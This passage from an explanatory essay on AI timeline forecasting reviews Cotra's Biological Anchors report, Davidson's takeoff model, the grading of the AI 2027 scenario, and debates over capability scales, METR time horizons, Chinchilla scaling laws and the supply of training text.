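At tenfold growth a year, raising the target a thousandfold delays reaching it by only three years. Cutting growth from tenfold to 2.5-fold a year delays reaching the billionfold target by almost 14 years.

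### Biological Anchors

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, shared her *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that it might contain errors. She wanted to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so she used the human brain as a guide. Her six "anchors" are guesses about which biological quantity is the right comparison. The figures come from Epoch AI's summary.

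| Anchor | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

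(Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.)

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Cotra's short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, and her long ones from 12 days to 32 years. She considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that spending would double every two years up to a ceiling, and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, these rates would increase effective computation about 2.5-fold a year. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

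### The input that was too low

Scott Alexander reviewed the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). In his view, most of its premises held up: AI improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and Cotra came close on both spending and the price of computation. But her estimate that algorithmic efficiency would rise by about 30% a year was much too low, since the best later estimate he had was a 200% rise, or a tripling, each year.

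Cotra's main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six well-known models from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet aim at it directly, as they can with a narrow test. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

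The adjustment added to the error, but more of the error came from the source. Halving every 16 months is equivalent to growth of about 1.7-fold a year, still far below threefold. Alexander thinks the source's figure was too low because matching AlexNet had become easy, and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks. Limited data may also have contributed. A later study of image recognition found a halving time of nine months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), although the study's margin of error (4 to 25 months) includes the older figure of 16 months.

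The difference between 1.3-fold and threefold annual growth compounds over time. After ten years, the first makes algorithms about 14 times as efficient and the second about 59,000 times.

The evidence against Cotra's growth rate is much stronger than the evidence against her date of 2050, which is still too far off to have been proved wrong. Alexander calls the date implausible because most people in the debate now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but he also helped write *AI 2027*, a rival forecast with a much earlier date. As recently as spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for very advanced AI.

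### How fast do algorithms improve?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several estimates published since 2020, including those by Ho and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues, and Scher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one capability scale, then calculates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level has fallen.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
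|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Every central estimate is far above Cotra's 1.3, so her figure was almost certainly too low, but it's much harder to say by how much. If each year training compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold, a billionfold gap could take anywhere from less than four years to ten years to close.

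The ranges are this wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they used and benchmarks saturate before anyone can follow them for long. Much of the gain may also come from better training data, which these methods can't separate from better algorithms.

Another problem with the crossing-time formula is that it treats algorithms and computing power as separate factors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A single invention can therefore produce growing gains for years, simply because developers keep training bigger models.

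The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such inventions, the other being a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that's right, a slowdown in computing power would also slow the measured progress in algorithms, and a forecaster who accounted only for the slowdown in computing power would predict too early a date. However, the largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

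### Davidson's revision and its report card

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required but replaced her steady growth rates. In his model, investment rises as AI becomes more valuable, and AI takes over a growing share of the research that improves AI. He also allowed for larger maximum spending. These changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. (He used 2053 as the Biological Anchors median, a year later than Epoch AI's figure.)

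Davidson listed the model's limitations himself. It has no separate input for data, leaves out delays between developing an AI system and deploying it, and assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods.

In February 2025 *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a post on LessWrong, compared Davidson's model with newer figures from Epoch AI. In the online version of the model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year and AI automated the whole economy around 2040. The measured growth was about twelvefold a year, with computation growing four- to fivefold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient.

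The post also lowered the estimate of the compute needed for full automation from Davidson's 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², a 5,000-fold reduction. It assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute full automation would take.

| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | About 2040 |
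| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Average over the post's scenarios, with growth slowing | About 2030 |

Correcting the growth rates alone brought the date only to late 2034 in this recalculation, which Alexander's retrospective cites as evidence that the correction brings it to 2030. The rest of the change came from the 2.5% figure, which the post describes as hard to support with data. Cotra's estimate for algorithms was the clearest mistake, but correcting it doesn't produce a date of 2030 unless the target is also closer than she thought.

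In the post's most aggressive scenario, AI would beat human researchers on, or saturate, nearly every older benchmark by about the end of 2025, and would automate all tasks by the end of 2026. AI passed the human level on RE-Bench in 2025 and had nearly saturated FrontierMath by September 2026, less than a year after the scenario's date. With less than a month of 2026 left, AI is nowhere near automating all tasks, so that prediction was off by much more.

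### Was the structure sound?

Alexander argues that the anchors hardly mattered because the extreme ones cancelled each other out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast date.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, doubts that the errors in Cotra's forecast cancel out. It compares Cotra to an economist whose forecast includes both the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens. Nobody would trust the middle of that forecast just because the two ends balanced. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the combined error is typically less than fivefold. But this doesn't hold if one input has no connection to reality, and the reply argues that the evolution anchor has none because worms account for most of the computation in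 it.

The reply also gives Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, more credit than Alexander does. Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method in 2021, partly because he expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. The reply argues that reasoning models were such an approach. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that reasoning had added roughly two years of progress with few extra resources, without changing the long-run trend. Even if that is right, a gain of two years would explain little of a twenty-year error.

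A less charitable explanation, suggested by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, is that social pressure had already determined Cotra's answer, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she'd had little freedom to do this, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed. Cotra's report in fact mentions an earlier one covering six fields, but she understood it to show similar or slightly slower progress, so using it wouldn't have given an earlier date.

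On balance, the testable part of the structure has done well, because effective compute has grown fairly steadily and AI has improved along with it. The anchors remain untested, since nobody will know how much compute AGI requires until someone builds it.

### *AI 2027* and its grades

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over all its coding early in 2027 and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. The story includes enough numbers for readers to check its predictions as time passes.

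The date in the title of AI 2027 is earlier than some of its authors expected. Todd points out that the scenario describes the most likely course of events, and that the median date is later because progress could be delayed for a long time. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median forecast of 2030 for an AI that codes better than the best humans.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July it revised the figure to about 75% as more data came in.

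| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Time horizon for coding at 80% success | Two different curves | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
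| AI's effect on the speed of research | Early gains, then steady growth | Far behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule |

The valuation reached the predicted level, but took about six months instead of two. Revenue later moved further ahead of the forecast. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

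The score for research speed-up is low mostly because the authors revised their starting point. A METR study published after the scenario convinced them that AI had been helping programmers less in early 2025 than they'd thought. The AI Futures Project has said this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

The time-horizon forecast has two results because the graph that the group first published contained an error. Actual progress is slightly ahead of a central path from the model behind the scenario, but well behind the curve on the graph. Comparing progress with the model's path is the better test of the model, while comparing it with the graph is the fairer test of what the public was told, since readers in 2025 had only the faulty curve.

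The AI Futures Project's overall grade ranges from 58% to 84% depending on how the predictions are averaged, largely because nearly half of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven predictions had a pace of 0.9 and the other eight, in four further categories, had a pace of 0.6. The average over all 15 predictions would be 0.74, but weighting the five categories equally would lower it to 0.66. The median of the individual predictions gives the highest grade because a few very low scores, such as the one for research speed-up, pull down a mean but barely affect a median.

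### Can the authors grade themselves?

The forecasters chose how to score their own predictions, so these grades could be biased. In their favour, they led with 65% in February when they could have led with 84%, and they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue also come from outside the group, so other people can check them. The research speed-up and much of the data on computing power are the group's own estimates, so readers have to take more on trust.

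The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, puts the pace at 70–90%. It leaves out some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been one of the clearest misses. It also leaves out some compute predictions, most of which had gone well, so the net effect isn't obvious. Because the 65% and 70–90% grades cover different predictions, comparing them can't show how much the pace changed.

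The update also reports many failures. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the authors say their biggest error was about public concern over AI. Outsiders have also been critical, including in a LessWrong post titled *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, but he takes the 70–90% figure from the group, so his verdict is only partly independent.

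Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, finds it reassuring that three ways of forecasting when AI will take over coding gave him almost the same date. The methods extend trends in time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors concede in the update that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

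The simplest version of the third method also calculates when a trend will cross a threshold. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that AI could take over once the speed-up reaches 20-fold. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from mid-2026, the speed-up would reach 20-fold in spring 2028. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he considers roughly the lowest believable figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

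## Whether progress is linear depends on the scale

Kokotajlo's calculation, like Cotra's, extends a trend until it reaches a threshold. The result depends on what the forecaster puts on the vertical axis, because results from the same models can appear as a straight line, a steepening curve or a sudden step.

The table covers six models released between March 2023 and August 2025. The capability scores come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A formula in the same paper converts these scores into time horizons. The last column shows what each model would score on an invented benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard.

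| Model | Capability score | Time horizon from the formula | Score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 0% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 8% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 99% |

The capability score rises in fairly even steps. The time horizon rises by 3 minutes between the first two models and by 73 minutes between the last two. On the invented benchmark, three models in a row score zero, and then the score jumps from 8% to 90% between o1 and o3. (Marking that gives no credit for a partly finished task can produce similar jumps.)

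The formula is time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability score − 4.58). Because the capability score is in the exponent, every gain of about 0.19 doubles the time horizon. The same models can therefore appear to improve steadily on a graph of Epoch AI's index and exponentially on a graph of time horizons.

### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal gaps stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has equal gaps and a true zero, so its values can also be compared as multiples, as when we say that a 20-kilogram suitcase is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one.

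Saying that one model is better than another requires only a ranking. Saying that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, because it compares the sizes of gaps, and saying that one model is "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale.

Test scores are a ratio scale for the number of right answers, but not for ability. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four.

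### Percentages near 0 and 100

A benchmark is most useful for comparing models that score in the middle. Epoch AI explains that it cannot distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one when both score 100%.

Scores at both ends of a test's scale have misled people. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 was too hard to show that GPT-4.5 was far more capable than GPT-2. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed scores of 0.0% for models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 and described the results as mostly a flat line. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

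Benchmark scores level off as they approach the highest achievable score, which is called saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows this with the multiple-choice test MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. The small gain after 2023 reflects the lack of room left on the test and is a poor measure of how much the models improved. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

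Log-odds reduce this distortion. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 50% accuracy, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0.

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
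| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is almost as large as the rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as the rise from 10% to 12%. This makes sense because a model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its right answers. Similarly, a model that goes from 96% to 98% has halved its mistakes.

Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, an increase of 0.71 in log-odds. Adding two percentage points a year gives a forecast of 14% five years later, while adding 0.71 log-odds a year gives 60%. Extending a percentage trend from near zero therefore tends to underestimate progress. In the upper half of the scale it tends to overestimate progress, and extending a rapid rise soon gives a score above 100%.

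Using log-odds doesn't make every forecast accurate, though. The FrontierMath score rose from 24% to about 41% in 2025. Repeating that gain in 2026 would bring it to 57% by the end of the year if measured in percentage points, or 60% in log-odds, but it had already reached 94% by September. Progress sped up on either scale, so the choice of scale explains very little of the error.

### Constructing Epoch AI's index

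The Epoch Capabilities Index uses log-odds to compare models that took different tests. Its basic formula is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The log-odds of the score are therefore the slope multiplied by the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores climb as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4.

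| Index value of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI starts with only a table of benchmark scores, many of them missing. A program searches for the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that took different ones. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model B scores 90% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. A score of 90% is 2.2 in log-odds, so B is 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and level with the hard one's. If model A took only the easy benchmark and scored 50%, and model C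 took only the hard one and scored 50%, C must be 22 points ahead of A.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. It then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have fixed values.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This assumption works fairly well. In the original paper, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Adding more coding tests to the index would therefore favour some companies' models over others.

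The method also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve that differs only in position and steepness. This assumption makes the gaps between index values meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The original paper found that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 might be twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people had found the later jump less impressive. The paper suggests that this might be because it had few scores for the oldest models.

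### Constructing a time horizon

METR started with 228 software tasks instead of benchmarks and paid engineers to attempt them, usually about four attempts per task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

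METR then runs each AI model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

Log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time in minutes)

Because the logarithm is base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by *b*. For a hypothetical model with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6, the log-odds fall to zero, a 50% chance of success, after seven doublings from one minute. Its 50% time horizon is therefore 2⁷, or 128 minutes. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so its 80% time horizon is about 26 minutes.

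The result is in real units of time, but it depends on who the people were and which tasks they did. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The result also depends on the shape of the fitted curve, which can wrongly lower a model's score when the model gets more answers right. Lewis reports that editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

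METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the data determine how difficulty relates to human time, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their two revised statistical models predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

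As models saturate this measure, the estimates become more uncertain rather than bunching up below a maximum, because few tasks remain that are hard enough to show where a model starts to fail. METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. The longest tasks at the time took people about 30 hours, and longer ones are expensive to time. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, having one person do a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. When Claude Mythos solved so many of the tasks that a forecaster worried it had "broken" the graph, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the measure has more room at higher success rates.

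### Lewis's case against any scale of general capability

In August 2026 Lewis argued that no existing measure can show how fast AI capability in general is growing. His argument has four main premises:

1. To say that AI is speeding up, slowing down or making an unusually large leap, someone needs an interval scale of capability.
2. Researchers measure things related to capability, such as test scores, and these can rise quickly while capability rises slowly, or the reverse.
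3. The measures that seem to have equal intervals get them from a statistical assumption, or from some other quantity, such as time.
4. No outside reference points show which scale is right, whereas freezing and boiling points helped scientists calibrate thermometers.

If all four premises are true, the data can show that a new model is better but not how much better. Lewis illustrates the second with football. Running speed has a ratio scale and fast players tend to be better, but sprint times alone don't measure how good a footballer is.

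The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Epoch AI's intervals come from the S-shaped curve, and Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all follow the same one. If each benchmark could have a curve of a different shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models. Choosing benchmarks with identical slopes would avoid part of the problem, because one unit of ability would then always add the same amount to the log-odds of a right answer. Lewis accepts that this would be an interval scale, but it would measure how well models answer benchmark questions rather than their general capability.

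He objects to time horizons because the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. A mathematics PhD student might solve a problem a thousand times faster than a child without being a thousand times more able. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If the time horizon were a literal measure of capability, this one update would count as more progress than the whole previous history of AI, because the gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293. On a logarithmic scale, the update is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

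That example also weakens his conclusion a little. If everyone can see that one scale gives absurd results, people must have some sense of how large the gaps are. Lewis concedes this, and also that replacing the S-curve with another reasonable curve would barely change the broad picture from Epoch AI's index. He denies only that this is precise enough to support claims about growth rates. He also suspects that changes in the tests caused some of the acceleration both measures show in 2024.

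### Forecasting without a true scale

The best reply to Lewis is that a forecast can name an operational threshold, an event people can check, such as a model scoring 80% on a particular test by a particular date. People can then settle the forecast just by checking whether a model reached that score in time. Most of the successful forecasts in the 2025 AI Digest survey named thresholds like this.

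A forecaster can also extend a trend without knowing the true scale of capability. Suppose the time horizon is 8 hours and doubles every four months. It will reach 128 hours after four doublings, or 16 months. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same trend is a straight line that rises by 1 every four months, so it goes from 3 to 7 in the same 16 months. Changing the scale doesn't change the date, provided the forecaster converts both the trend and the threshold. Expecting a different pattern of growth does change it. Someone who saw the horizon rise from 4 to 8 hours and expected another 4 hours every four months would predict that reaching 128 hours would take ten years. Past data can help the forecaster decide which pattern to expect.

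Lewis replies that when forecasters such as Cotra and Davidson extend a trend to a threshold, the claim that something important will happen there depends entirely on the threshold. A forecast of a one-month time horizon could come true without AI being able to do a month of ordinary work. There is some evidence of such a gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's trend implied.

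The reply therefore works for forecasts of measurable events, but it doesn't justify the general claim that AI capability is growing exponentially. Lewis similarly advises breaking broad questions into specific ones and, for the overall picture, giving most weight to economic figures, because people already know why they care about unemployment or income.

### How much public data there is

Even a forecast with a clear threshold needs comparable data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. He had set out to forecast capability milestones from training compute, but found too few systems with the figures he needed. Open-weight models in the table are ones anyone can download.

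| Public data available | Closed models (27) | Open-weight models (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven systems had both figures. A forecaster could fit a line to them, but they come from a few companies that disclosed enough about their training, so the line might not describe other systems.

Costa also counted 71 quantitative results in his records, mostly benchmark scores, of which 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks or timings are unrepresentative, all 52 results have the same flaw. The percentage partly reflects what Costa chose to collect, and he warns that it doesn't describe the whole field.

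His last test concerned changes to the measure itself. In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with the current 228, raising the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes in estimated time horizons mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs. Costa compared seven systems that had results from both versions. The slope linking the two sets of time horizons on a logarithmic scale was 1.21, whereas it would have been 1 if the new version had simply multiplied every time horizon by the same number.

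With that slope, a doubling on the old version becomes a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A time horizon that doubled every six months on the old version would double about every five months on the new version, even with the same AI models. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems.

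He ran the same comparison on six models that had taken both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages and 0.98 in log-odds. In log-odds, the new test therefore looks like the old one with a fixed amount of difficulty added, while in percentages it appears to spread models further apart. Six models are too few to show which description is right.

Costa asks forecasters to state the version of the test, the tools and computing budget the model had, and how they linked old results to new ones. Forecasts based on training compute face a more serious obstacle, because none of the closed models from 2026 in his sample has a public compute estimate. Outsiders therefore can't use those models to check whether time horizons still rise with compute as they did before.

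## Diminishing returns and the supply of training data

Outsiders can't check how ability rises with compute in the newest closed models, but researchers have measured a narrower quantity, prediction error. They have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, for how a model's prediction error falls as model size, data or compute grows.

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team then built to test its conclusions:

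Loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The loss is the log loss used to score forecasts, averaged over tokens, so a model with a loss of 2 typically gave the correct next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's next words are never fully predictable. Its fitted value was 1.69, which means that even a perfect model would typically give the actual next token a probability of only about 18%. The term *A*/*N*^*a* is the loss added by the model's limited size, with *A* = 406.4 and *a* = 0.34. *B*/*D*^*b* is the loss added by the limited amount of training text, with *B* = 410.7 and *b* = 0.28. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss.

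Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the formula gives a total loss of about 1.94, of which 0.083 comes from the model's limited size and 0.163 from its limited data. These two reducible terms make up only about an eighth of the total.

### Why each improvement costs more

To halve the reducible loss, a developer can halve both terms. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as many tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the compute rises by 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91 times. Starting from Chinchilla, three halvings would look like this:

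| Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 91 | 540 billion | 17 trillion | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 8,300 | 4.1 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| 760,000 | 32 trillion | 2,400 trillion | 0.03 | 1.72 |

The figure of 91 depends heavily on the exponents, and the published ones were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. A Chinchilla co-author confirmed that the errors arose because the fitting program had stopped too early. The published formula also implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter,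 whereas the corrected formula gives about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the same formula to their own models, which were much smaller and trained on different text.

| Fit | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Time needed if compute grows fivefold a year |
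|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 91 times | 2.8 years |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 49 times | 2.4 years |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 57 times | 2.5 years |

The advice to increase model size and data in about equal proportion has held up better than the formula's predictions of loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts the loss of large models poorly from small ones, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in size grows. A rival law in *Skaling* (2026) cut the error on the most distant predictions by 84% in one comparison, but by only 6% in another. The table of halvings is therefore a guide to the shape of the curve, and its last rows are far beyond anything researchers have tested.

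The last column of the table of fits shows why AI can keep improving steadily despite diminishing returns. Each extra unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, but developers have been multiplying their compute rather than adding equal amounts. If compute grows fivefold every year, the published exponents imply that the reducible loss falls by about 22% a year. Chips, power and money limit how long that growth can last.

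The absolute improvement still shrinks each year, because it is 22% of a smaller number. But a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability. Chinchilla used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which was four times as large and trained on about a quarter of the text. Chinchilla's prediction error on one large sample of web pages was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.6% on the multiple-choice test MMLU against Gopher's 60%, which means about a fifth fewer wrong answers. In 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted, on average, that the top MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that score 15 months early.

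One reason is that loss is an average over every token, many of which are either easy or impossible to guess. Learning to predict a few important tokens may barely change that average. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by less than 1%, from 3.347 to 3.317. Its score rose by 10.2 points on one reading-comprehension test and by 2.2 on a science test, while two of the eight measures didn't improve.

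Loss is still informative, since Qin and colleagues found that models with the same loss had about the same benchmark results, however they had been trained. But the curve that links loss to results has to be measured for each kind of task, and the Chinchilla law doesn't give its shape. Concluding from the law alone that useful progress must be fading therefore means assuming a shape for that curve.

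### How much text is there?

The third row of the table of halvings requires 200 trillion tokens, and the fourth requires 2,400 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, or roughly 240 trillion words, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and already allows for training on the same text more than once.

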